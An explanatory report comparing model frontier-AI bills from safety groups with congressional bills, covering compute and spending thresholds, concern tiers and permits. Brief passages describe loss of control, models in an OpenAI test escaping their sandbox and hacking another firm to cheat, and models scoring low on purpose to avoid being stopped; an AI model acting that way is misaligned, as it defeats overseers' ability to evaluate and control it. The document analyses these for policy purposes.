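# Model Frontier AI Bills Written by AI Safety Groups

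## What a model bill is and who has written them for advanced AI

A model bill is a complete draft statute that people outside a legislature write for legislators to adopt or borrow from. It has the parts of a real bill, such as definitions, duties and penalties, but no bill number and no legal force. American lawyers have written model laws for more than a century. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, wrote the Uniform Commercial Code jointly with the American Law Institute, and every state has enacted all or most of it. The Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962 changed the criminal law of most states, though few adopted it in full. Trade associations and campaign groups also write model bills, for narrower purposes. Most model bills are written for state legislatures, where members have few staff and the same text can be used in all fifty states.

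Since 2023, a handful of AI safety groups, which work to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, have written model bills for frontier AI systems, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the most capable of their time. The most complete American examples were offered to Congress. The case for offering a finished bill is less obvious there than in a state legislature, because Congress can enact a text only once and has its own professional drafters, but the groups have given reasons for preferring a bill to a policy paper.

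One reason AI safety groups write model legislation is that legislators have asked for proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, reports in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that members of both the House and the Senate wanted to know which concrete legislative proposals would help. Another reason is that few drafts existed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* offered a draft treaty in late 2023 to limit the computing power used to train AI, on the ground that international governance had attracted wide interest but very few drafts.

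Drafting a full bill also requires decisions that a paper can leave open. A paper may recommend that the government review dangerous models, but a drafter has to decide which models are covered, which office reviews them, how long it has, and what happens to a company that doesn't comply. The Senate bill S. 5616, one of the texts compared below, even defines "person".

The Center for AI Policy, the Washington group behind the two fullest American drafts, had a more tactical reason. Its *Model Legislation*, a 2025 web page, invited congressional offices to use some or all of the text, split off a small portion, or work with the group on a compromise. The group did not mind losing the credit, writing that "the important thing for us is to move these policies forward".

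A finished statute is easier to attack than a recommendation, because opponents can quote its numbers and penalties, while a recommendation can be softened in conversation. The Center admitted that its 2025 text was "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was then discussing, but also described it as something like the minimum that would have to pass to give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. That description is hard to reconcile with the Center's offer to break the bill up, since any one piece would fall short of the minimum. The Center's answer was that every step toward the policies was a step in the right direction. It also kept a separate list of three "bite-sized" policies for offices that found the full bill too much.

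### From model bill to law

Only a sitting member can file a bill in Congress. A member who likes a model bill will usually send it to the chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory language. Copies of bills can show the office's involvement. One copy of Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) still has the heading "Senate Legislative Counsel", a time stamp from the evening of 24 March 2026, and blanks for the bill number and committee. Because the office redrafts so much, a bill may keep an outside group's idea but not its wording.

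The member may then choose to circulate a discussion draft, which is bill text released for comment before filing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is one example. It is labeled "discussion draft" at the top and has no bill number or line stating the bill's purpose. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026.

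Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft ran to 269 pages and covered so many subjects that, filed whole, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split it up so that each piece could go to the committee with authority over its subject, and the piece on frontier AI became the FRONTIER Act. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July 2026, still has a blank for the bill number and a space for the member's signature. Obernolte filed it the next day as H.R. 9925. It was then an introduced bill, with a public record of its sponsors and of each action on it.

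The Speaker sends a House bill to one or more committees, and most bills go no further. A committee that wants to act holds a hearing, amends the text and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. Eleven bills from the Obernolte–Trahan package cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, and by 17 September none had come to the floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow." A bill that passes one chamber must pass the other in identical words. It then becomes law if the president signs it or two-thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto.

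All of this has to happen within a single two-year Congress. Bills that have not become law by its end expire, and sponsors must reintroduce them in the next one. Most of the bills discussed here were introduced in the 119th Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027.

Two of the texts take other routes. In Britain, an MP outside the government can introduce a private member's bill, but the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable and such bills rarely become law. MIRI's text is strictly a model treaty, which governments would have to negotiate and, in the United States, two-thirds of the Senate would then have to approve. Like a model bill, it gives officials wording to start from.

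### The Center for AI Policy and its two drafts

The Center, which has since closed, described itself as a nonpartisan research organisation working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Jason Green-Lowe was its executive director, and it addressed its work to Congress and the federal agencies. Its first model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (here, the 2024 draft), combined government permits, monitoring of AI hardware, changes to civil liability, a new federal office and emergency powers.

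The draft was online by 11 March 2024, the date of the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024). That page says the draft corresponds to "Line of Effort 4", which proposed an AI regulatory agency and a legal liability regime, in the Action Plan of Gladstone AI, a small American company. The State Department had commissioned the 284-page plan, for which Gladstone approached more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories. The page does not claim joint authorship, and the Center praised the plan while noting that it did not agree with every suggestion. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), a 9 April reissue of the page, kept most of the wording but dropped the passage about Gladstone.

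The Center for AI Policy formally launched its bill the same day in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Green-Lowe argued that private companies lack the incentives to deal with the risk fully, and that federal law would have to provide both monitoring and the power to intervene quickly in an emergency. A one-page summary and a section-by-section explainer accompanied the bill.

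The 2024 draft is model legislation, and any web page that lists it as a Senate bill is wrong. The Center's release uses the term "model legislation" throughout and names no sponsor. The mistake is easy to make because "Act of 2024" reads like the title of a filed bill and a real Senate bill on the same subject, S. 5616, dates from the same year.

A little over a year later the Center replaced its first text with the Responsible AI Act of 2025 (the 2025 draft), which it announced on 29 April 2025 and posted in full on 30 April. The Center again published a summary and explainer, and this time added a cost estimate and a policy brief. Congressional offices ask early what a bill would cost, so the estimate suggests the Center was preparing for meetings with staff as well as publicity.

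### The risks the drafters had in mind

The Center acknowledged job loss, invasion of privacy, bias and error as problems, but it drafted its bill to address events that could kill millions of people or bring down civilisation. It named terrorists using AI to create biological weapons, AI destabilising the international order enough to cause all-out war, and AI escaping human oversight, gradually or suddenly, and taking control of the world's physical and economic resources. Researchers call the third danger loss of control. They fear that a capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended and resist being corrected or switched off.

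The Center's list omits cyberattack, but the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, includes it. The bill's findings cite warnings from the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence community that advanced AI could help in developing biological, chemical, cyber, radiological or nuclear weapons. Neither the findings nor the stated purposes of the office the bill would create mention loss of control, though the office would study "unforeseen challenges".

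This difference affects drafting. Someone who worries mainly about misuse can reasonably wait to test a system until it is ready for release, while someone who worries about loss of control has reason to step in during training, since the danger could begin inside the developer's computers.

By late 2026 the two lists had begun to merge. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the new Congress to concentrate on cybersecurity after recent breaches involving AI agents. It also described a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell that would require developers to report both dangerous cyber capabilities and loss of control over autonomous agents.

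### The texts compared

The table is current as of December 2026. The first four texts come from advocacy or research groups and the other four from members of Congress.

| Text | Date | Drafter or sponsor | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the 2024 draft) | Online by 11 March 2024; launch 9 April 2024 | Center for AI Policy | Model bill; the 2025 draft replaced it |
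| Responsible AI Act of 2025 (the 2025 draft) | 29–30 April 2025 | Center for AI Policy | Model bill; the Center has closed |
| An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence | November 2025 | MIRI | Draft treaty; illustrative |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | September 2026 | ControlAI; Alex Sobel MP | Private member's bill, without government backing |
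| Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S. 5616) | 19 December 2024 | Sen. Mitt Romney and four co-sponsors | Expired with the 118th Congress |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) | 29 September 2025 | Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Went to Senate Commerce Committee; not law |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 | Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | In House committees; Trahan is reworking it |
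| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Announcement 3 September 2026; text 23 September | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | In committee in both chambers |

Four members of MIRI's technical governance team wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to hold off superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. In the annotated version, the four warn that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that they expect different parts of the text to end up in different treaties.

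ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the British bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The day before its introduction, MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that the Labour MP Alex Sobel would propose it on 8 September 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* confirms that he introduced it. It is the only text in the table that a safety group openly drafted and a legislator then introduced. That is an achievement for a campaign, though MLex notes that MPs often use private members' bills to raise awareness of an issue.

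Of the congressional bills, S. 5616 was pending for the shortest time. Romney, a Utah Republican, filed it with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent on 19 December 2024, fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended. It is useful here as evidence of what a bipartisan group of senators would sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is also bipartisan, sponsored by Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* stresses that participation would be compulsory for developers above a set threshold of computing power.

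Accounts differ on the dates of the 2026 bills. Crowell & Moring puts the introduction of the FRONTIER Act in June, when the discussion draft came out, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the filing on 23 July, with referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and additionally to Science, Space, and Technology. The sponsors of the ban bill announced it on 3 September and unveiled the text on 23 September. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* refers to "forthcoming legislation". The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* dates the Senate filing to 23 September and the House filing to 24 September. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

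Both 2026 proposals will need to be reintroduced in January to continue. Sanders intends to revive his, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. After the November elections, Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, with Donald Trump still in the White House. The FRONTIER Act had eleven co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but its bipartisan authorship is in doubt. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes.

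## Which AI systems the drafts cover

To single out the AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, drafters have relied on the computing power used to train a system, the money its developer spends, and what the system can do. Computing power is usually counted in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total for a training run is a rough measure of a model's size. This total is practical for drafters to use because a developer can work it out before training starts, from the number of chips and the length of the run, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

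In its 2024 draft, the Center for AI Policy combined computing power with tests of ability to define which AI systems were covered. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a section-by-section commentary in his AI newsletter, is the fullest reading of the draft. It quotes the main definitions and paraphrases most other provisions, so the account below is close to the Center's wording on the definitions but depends on his reading for the duties.

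### Four levels of concern

The draft's lowest tier, low-concern, covers AI systems without any capability likely to pose a major security risk. Under the Center's initial rule, any system that used less than 10^24 FLOP in its final training run would count as low-concern, and its developer would have no duties.

Medium-concern systems have a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose a major security risk. The draft's example is a system that turns out somewhat more powerful or less well controlled than its makers expected, and so speeds up work on biological weapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous agents. The starting rule put every system at or above 10^24 FLOP in this tier unless it met the test for a higher one.

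A system would be high-concern if it had at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or if its capabilities were at or very near the frontier of AI development, where the threats "are not yet fully understood". The second test would cover the most advanced systems of the day even if nobody had found anything dangerous in them. Developers of high-concern systems would need government permits.

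The Center left the top class, extremely high-concern, undefined. The new agency would have 12 months from enactment to write the definition and 30 months to write the deployment rules, so the class could exist for 18 months without its own deployment rules. The draft listed what the agency should consider: whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether there are mathematical proofs that it is robustly aligned (that it will reliably pursue the goals its makers intend), and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, copy itself autonomously, or speed up science and engineering enough to threaten national security. Zvi thought no system powerful enough to belong in the class could meet these conditions with present methods, though a future technique for proofs might change that. He read the class as a ban whose threshold the Center had yet to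 set. He complained about the missing definition but noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had left similar gaps in their own safety frameworks.

By 1 September each year, the agency's head would have to review the high-concern thresholds and revise any that were inadequate. Zvi wanted the review to also cover whether each threshold was still necessary, because checking only for adequacy tends to make the rules stricter. A grandfather clause exempted existing systems.

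### What a medium-concern developer would have to do

The medium tier was the draft's early-warning system. Before training, a developer would register a plan stating who was doing the training, where it would take place (including any cloud services), the most computing power it would use, the system's purpose, and its final scores on benchmarks (standard tests, usually fixed sets of questions or tasks) chosen by the agency. Asking for scores before training is odd if read literally, as Zvi pointed out, but it makes more sense as a request for a forecast, since elsewhere the draft gave permit applicants credit for showing they could predict their systems' capabilities.

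Once training began, the developer would have to test the system every month. If the system reached 80% on any listed benchmark, it would count as high-concern, and the developer would have to report the result and stop training. Until then, the developer would not need official approval. This is a much lighter burden than a permit requirement if the tests are cheap to run and the system stays below 80%.

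### A model's path through the tiers

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model on 1,000 chips, each sustaining 5×10^14 FLOP per second. That is about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading training chip when the draft appeared. Together the chips would perform 10^24 operations in about 23 days. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, that would cost about $1.4 million.

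If the company stops on day 22, the model has used 9.5×10^23 FLOP and is low-concern. If the company plans a 90-day run, which would use about 3.9×10^24 FLOP, it must register before starting. If the model scores 60% on the listed benchmarks at the first monthly test, training continues. If it then scores 82% on one of them at the second test, on day 60, the company must stop with a third of the run left and needs permits to continue.

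In this example, a run that ends on day 25 has passed 10^24 and belongs in the medium tier, but it could finish before any monthly test is due. The agency could fix this by rule, for instance by requiring a test at the end of every run.

The computing power used to train real models varies very widely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks it for notable models, estimates about 2×10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 5×10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). When developers publish enough detail, multiplying the number of parameters in use at a time by the number of training tokens (word fragments), and then by six, gives a rough estimate. Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to about 8×10^23. V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has about 37 billion parameters active at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3×10^24.

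| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on the 1,000 chips above | Thresholds it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B (2023) | about 8×10^23 | 19 days | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3×10^24 | 2.5 months | 10^24 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2×10^25 | 16 months | 10^24, 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5×10^26 | 32 years | 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 |

The European Union's AI Act uses a training compute threshold of 10^25 operations, while S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act both use 10^26. The 2024 draft would very likely have classified GPT-4 as high-concern if the model had been new in April 2024, because it was still near the frontier. Since GPT-4 was already released, the grandfather clause would have exempted it.

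### The fast track and the narrow label

The Center proposed a fast track through the permit process, with a form of less than two pages, for systems that need a lot of computing power but do only one job. Its examples were self-driving cars, navigation systems, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, tools for finding mineral deposits, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators.

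A weather model might rarely need the fast track, because permits applied to high-concern systems and such a model has little chance of scoring 80% on a test of general knowledge. Companies that adapt a powerful general model to a narrow job are more likely to use the fast track. Zvi suspected that it was mainly meant for small adaptations of this kind, and he thought it made sense to leave alone a firm that adapts a large language model for its recommendation engine.

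He thought eligibility should depend on what the underlying model could do, but the test depended mostly on what the developer meant the system for. He also doubted that image generators belonged on the list. Jules Robins, the only other person to take up Zvi's public request to read the bill, raised the harder case of narrow tasks that are best done by a system with very broad abilities. For example, forecasting supply and demand well might mean predicting much of what happens on Earth. A company could train such a system under a narrow label and end up with something close to a general one. Zvi did not think the label would have led to much lighter treatment under the draft, and he thought the EU's rules were much worse on this point. Even so, the examples don't show how an official would tell a system with a narrow purpose from one with narrow abilities, and the abbreviated form leaves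 little room for evidence.

### How later texts drew the line

The Center's 2025 draft is narrower. It covers only the largest general-purpose systems and exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, as well as makers of narrow AI with limited applications (Center for AI Policy, 2025). At the rental price in the example above, $1 billion would buy about 7×10^26 FLOP, some 700 times the 2024 threshold. The comparison is loose because the exemption depends on a developer's spending, while the 2024 threshold applied to a single training run. A start-up with a $1.4 million training run would have had to register under the 2024 draft but would have been exempt under the 2025 draft. The same would be true of DeepSeek if the budget for V3 was anywhere near what its computing power implies.

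S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill, defines one class of covered models. A covered model must have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and it must be either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The second alternative partly meets Robins's objection because a specialised biology model can be covered, although 10^26 operations would be an enormous training run for one.

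The last condition, that the model be accessible to users in the United States, fits awkwardly with the bill's main safeguard, a review before deployment. Outside users usually cannot reach a model before it is deployed, so under a literal reading the bill might not cover a model until the time for reviewing it had passed. The sponsors surely didn't intend that, and a court would probably reject that reading, but a developer's lawyers could argue for it.

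The FRONTIER Act's threshold is also 10^26, but it defines training more carefully. The 2024 draft counted only the "final training run". LegiScan's text of the FRONTIER Act counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) or other substantial modification by the developer. This matters because developers now use a good deal of computing power on a model after its main run. The bill covers only foundation models, which it defines as trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. It excludes narrow systems, so they need no fast track, and here too a lot depends on what a developer says a model is for.

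It then sorts companies into tiers, whereas the 2024 draft sorted systems. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office explains that each higher tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report serious safety incidents |
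| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly outside audit; register |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

A small company with a dangerous model therefore has fewer duties than a large company with a harmless one. This is easier to defend as a way to spare small firms paperwork than as a measure of risk. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly acknowledges this limitation in a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation.

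### Was 10^24 too low?

Zvi liked most of the 2024 draft but thought its threshold was too low, and named it as one of the places where the bill's burden was too great. The threshold was low compared with other proposals of the time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used 10^26. Häggström (2023), in *AI-frågan*, quotes an argument for registering large training runs, with 10^26 as an example of where to start. The *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, another group worried about extreme risks, proposed a registration tier based on early signs of dangerous ability, with no computing threshold. Its next tier began at 10^26, or with evidence that a system substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or had low-level autonomy.

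A low threshold mainly burdens developers who pose little danger. As the example above shows, spending a few million dollars would have put a company in the medium tier, and each further gain in chip performance would have brought in more companies. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25, ten times the Center's threshold. An agency that had to read the plans and scores of every developer above 10^24 would spend much of its time on models years behind the best.

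DeepSeek is the strongest evidence on the other side. It released V3 on 26 December 2024, a week after the senators filed S. 5616, and by the estimate above the model used about a thirtieth of the computing power needed to fall under that bill. The 2024 draft would have covered V3, at least on paper. Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a similar point about California's frontier AI law, which also uses 10^26. DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell outside the law, although tests by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar American models. Vulnerability to jailbreaking is not the same as the ability to cause a catastrophe, so the tests don't prove that 10^26 was too high, but they do suggest that models below it can have weak safeguards.

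A low threshold does less harm if developers can easily get exempted from it. In the EU, a model above 10^25 is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider can contest this. The commentary at artificialintelligenceact.eu urges the European Commission to make contesting the presumption quick and reliable, update the threshold, and explore criteria other than computing power. The 2024 draft had a short form for high-concern systems with a narrow use, but Zvi describes no comparable exemption from the medium tier. Adding such an exemption would probably have answered much of the complaint about 10^24.

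### Why a computing threshold dates

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that compute-based definitions may not last, because frontier laboratories have already trained sophisticated models with less computing power than earlier ones needed. As an illustration, if the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 could be matched in 2026 by one that took 2.5×10^25, well below a 10^26 threshold.

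A commenter on *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, the group's 2023 launch post, suggested counting "effective compute", or FLOP adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The idea is sound in principle, but someone has to measure the improvements, and developers keep their best methods secret. Computing power is appealing partly because a company can calculate it for itself in advance, and the adjustment would remove much of that advantage.

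The alternative is to let officials move the threshold, and the bills differ on which way it can go. The 2024 draft's yearly review was designed to tighten the threshold, while the FRONTIER Act allows officials only to loosen it. Under LegiScan's text, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, and must consider an increase at least every two years. The same provision requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower a computing threshold. If a company like DeepSeek built a dangerous system with 5×10^25 FLOP, the official could not lower the threshold to cover it and would have to ask Congress to do so. S. 5616 favored neither direction, but it only required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to Congress every two years. Similarly,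 under California's law, a state department will report each year, starting in 2027, on whether the thresholds still fit, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

Developers can also get around a computing threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one and may take very little computation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that New York's RAISE Act, as it then stood, also covered small models distilled from large ones. The FRONTIER Act's definition has no such clause. A company that fine-tunes its own large model must add up all the computation, but one that distils the same model into a new one can apparently start the count from zero.

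### Spending as a trigger

A dollar threshold is simple to explain and spares small developers, which is presumably why the Center adopted one in 2025. New York's 2025 text used $100 million in spending on computing power. But a fixed sum buys more computation each year as chips improve, so a dollar threshold loosens unless someone adjusts it. To address this, a response to the same launch post suggested using a training cost of about $10 million as the trigger and writing a yearly reduction into the bill.

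Revenue is a worse test than spending for deciding which developers to cover, because an AI laboratory can raise billions before it sells anything. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay that welcomes the FRONTIER Act, calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion by the essay's account and had published almost nothing about its work. The essay says the new bill closes the loophole, since any developer above the 10^26 threshold now has the basic duties from the first day, and the spending test doesn't depend on how a company chooses to account for its costs.

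A large frontier developer must meet a spending test and also have more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would therefore stay in the bottom tier, which requires neither a published safety framework nor a yearly audit. Changing one "both" to "either" in the definition would cover such a laboratory, but also companies that spend little on AI.

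### Tests of ability

Tests of ability measure what worried the drafters more directly than counts of chips or dollars do, but they go out of date quickly, as the Center's 2023 proposal shows. That proposal had no tiers, and a model that met any one of several triggers would have come under the proposed licensing authority. One trigger was a score just above Llama 2's 68.9% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. Thomas Larsen, the Center's first executive director, explained that there was little point in regulating weaker models, because anyone who wanted one could use Llama 2, while stronger models might plausibly be turned into something dangerous.

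A commenter under the launch post wrote that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70% on MMLU and were "laughably far from threats". GPT-4 had reached 89% with careful prompting and a correction for errors in the exam. The commenter expected Llama models to pass 80% within six months. It took slightly longer. Meta reported 82% for Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, nine days after the Center launched its new draft with an 80% trigger. If MMLU was on the new list, the trigger would have covered a model that anyone could download, and within a year or two it would have covered almost every serious general-purpose system.

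The same commenter proposed setting the threshold as a percentage of the best current performance, with an agency resetting it each year. A relative threshold doesn't become outdated as models improve, but it doesn't track danger well, since the best model of a harmless generation would still be covered while last year's dangerous one might drop out. The 2024 draft's high-concern tier kept dangerous systems from dropping out by covering any system with a dangerous capability, as well as systems near the frontier. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a fixed reference point instead. It lets a developer rely on light precautions while its models stay behind the frontier of, for example, early 2024 and score well below both that year's leading models and human experts on inexpensive tests of worrying skills. The template doesn't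 extend this to models specially trained on chemical or biological data, which could be dangerous despite a low general score.

Cheating is harder to deal with than obsolescence. Under the 2024 draft, a developer could carry on if its model scored 79% but had to stop at 80%, so it gained by scoring low. It could leave material resembling the test out of the training data, or choose a weak way of prompting the model. The Center's draft made it a crime to sabotage a score deliberately to reduce scrutiny, but poor prompting is hard to distinguish from sabotage. Models can cheat too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into another company's systems and obtained information that helped them cheat. Those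 models inflated their results, which would bring more scrutiny under a threshold rule. A model that wanted to avoid being stopped would instead have reason to score low, and its result would look reassuring.

These limits are a reason to use capability tests alongside other triggers, so that a system missed by one can still be covered by another. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* recommends several thresholds, including training compute, any one of which would bring a system under scrutiny. The 2024 draft came fairly close to this above 10^24, where a system could move up because of its test scores, a dangerous capability or its nearness to the frontier. Below 10^24, the only initial trigger was computation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends reassessing and reclassifying systems at defined points throughout their lives. The Center's draft required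 monthly tests in the medium tier but none for low-concern systems, so it had no routine way of discovering that an efficient small model had become dangerous.

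## Permits issued by a government agency

The heaviest duty in the 2024 draft required developers of high-concern systems to get government permits before going ahead. The Center for AI Policy listed permitting first among the draft's key policies. Today a software company can usually release a program when it likes and answer for any harm afterwards. Under the draft, these developers would first have to persuade officials that the release was safe.

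American law already works this way for some products. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how courts might treat AI rules, describes three precedents. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and, separately, the right to manufacture copies of it. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a new drug from early research through trials and review to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to run it.

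The Center divided AI development into four activities and required a permit for each because their dangers differ. For example, thieves can copy a model that its developer never meant to release, and people worried about loss of control have to consider what a system might do during training.

### What each permit allowed

The table follows Zvi's reading of the draft. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model.

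| Permit | What it allowed | When the holder had to apply again | What the agency would score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Use of one specific collection of AI hardware | On substantially changing or adding to the collection | Identity checks on customers and controls over them; cybersecurity; protection against physical theft |
| Training | Training of one particular system | On adding features that the original permit did not include | Maximum intended capabilities and why they are safe; a theory of how capabilities will develop; plans for surprises, including a full halt; computing budget and schedule; protection against the model's escape; plans for sharing information and detecting intruders |
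| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | For any other set | Knowledge of customers' real identities; protection against theft; limiting access to permit holders; how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | Release of a final model version to a specific set of users | On substantially changing the model or the users | Evidence of reliable alignment; tracing, monitoring and shutdown plans; control over where people use the model and how they alter it; danger of self-replication, faster AI progress or catastrophic misuse |

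The draft did not make clear what counted as a new feature. When Zvi asked Gemini, Google's AI model, its answer was that a new button for clearing chat history might count but an improvement in speed or efficiency would not, though he pointed out that the efficiency gain matters more for safety. Gemini's reading has no legal weight, but a developer's lawyers would have faced the same question, and a cautious firm might have applied for permits it did not need. A test based on ability, such as whether a change could raise the system's score on the agency's benchmarks, would have been easier to apply.

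The rule on users raised a similar problem, since every successful product gains users. Zvi thought it would make sense to let developers choose between a permit for general release and a narrower one with looser standards, for instance for research.

### One company's path to release

Larkfield is our name for the invented company from earlier whose model scored 82% on day 60 of a 90-day training run. The score made its system high-concern, so Larkfield has stopped training and needs permits to finish. It also already holds the weights of a high-concern system, and Zvi's account mentions no grace period in which to apply for the weights permit, a problem that may be an oversight in the draft.

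Larkfield rents its 1,000 chips. The hardware permit's criteria cover checking customers and guarding a building, so the cloud company that owns the chips would probably apply for that permit. Larkfield applies for the other two permits it needs now, one for training and one for weights.

Larkfield's training application has to state the most capable system the company intends to build and explain why that system would be safe. It also has to include a theory of how the model's abilities will grow and a plan for what to do if the theory is wrong. Larkfield must describe how it would keep the model from escaping during training, and who in the company and in government would receive which information during the run. For any permit, the agency would also score the applicant's plans for insurance and for detecting and reporting incidents, its record of forecasting its systems' capabilities,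 and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to keep its promises. If Larkfield forecast a benchmark score of 70% when it registered, the 82% score will count against it.

Three human judges, whom the draft calls "AI Judges", then decide the application. The agency chooses each panel at random, and private technical evaluators help the judges. The panel can approve, refuse, ask for revisions, or approve with conditions. Those conditions might include outside audits, tests in which hired experts try to break into the company's systems, a cap on computing power, or watermarks (hidden marks showing that AI produced a text or image). The agency can also require insurance. If its rules leave out any precaution on the draft's list, it must explain why.

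The panel is supposed to decide within 60 days, but the draft allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the staff to do so. Zvi describes no rule that would turn a missed deadline into an approval. If Larkfield keeps renting its chips at the earlier price of $2.50 per chip per hour and can't use them for anything else, a 60-day wait costs $3.6 million, two-thirds of the $5.4 million it budgeted for the whole run.

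Suppose the panel approves on day 120, with conditions, and Larkfield completes its last 30 days of training on day 150. A deployment permit covers the final version of a model, so Larkfield can't get a full decision on release until that version exists. If it applies immediately and the second panel also takes 60 days, the model reaches its first users on day 210. Without permits it would have been ready on day 90, so the delay is four months even though the agency met every target and nobody asked for a revision. Larkfield could have avoided much of the delay by applying for a training permit at the start, but it expected to stay in the medium tier.

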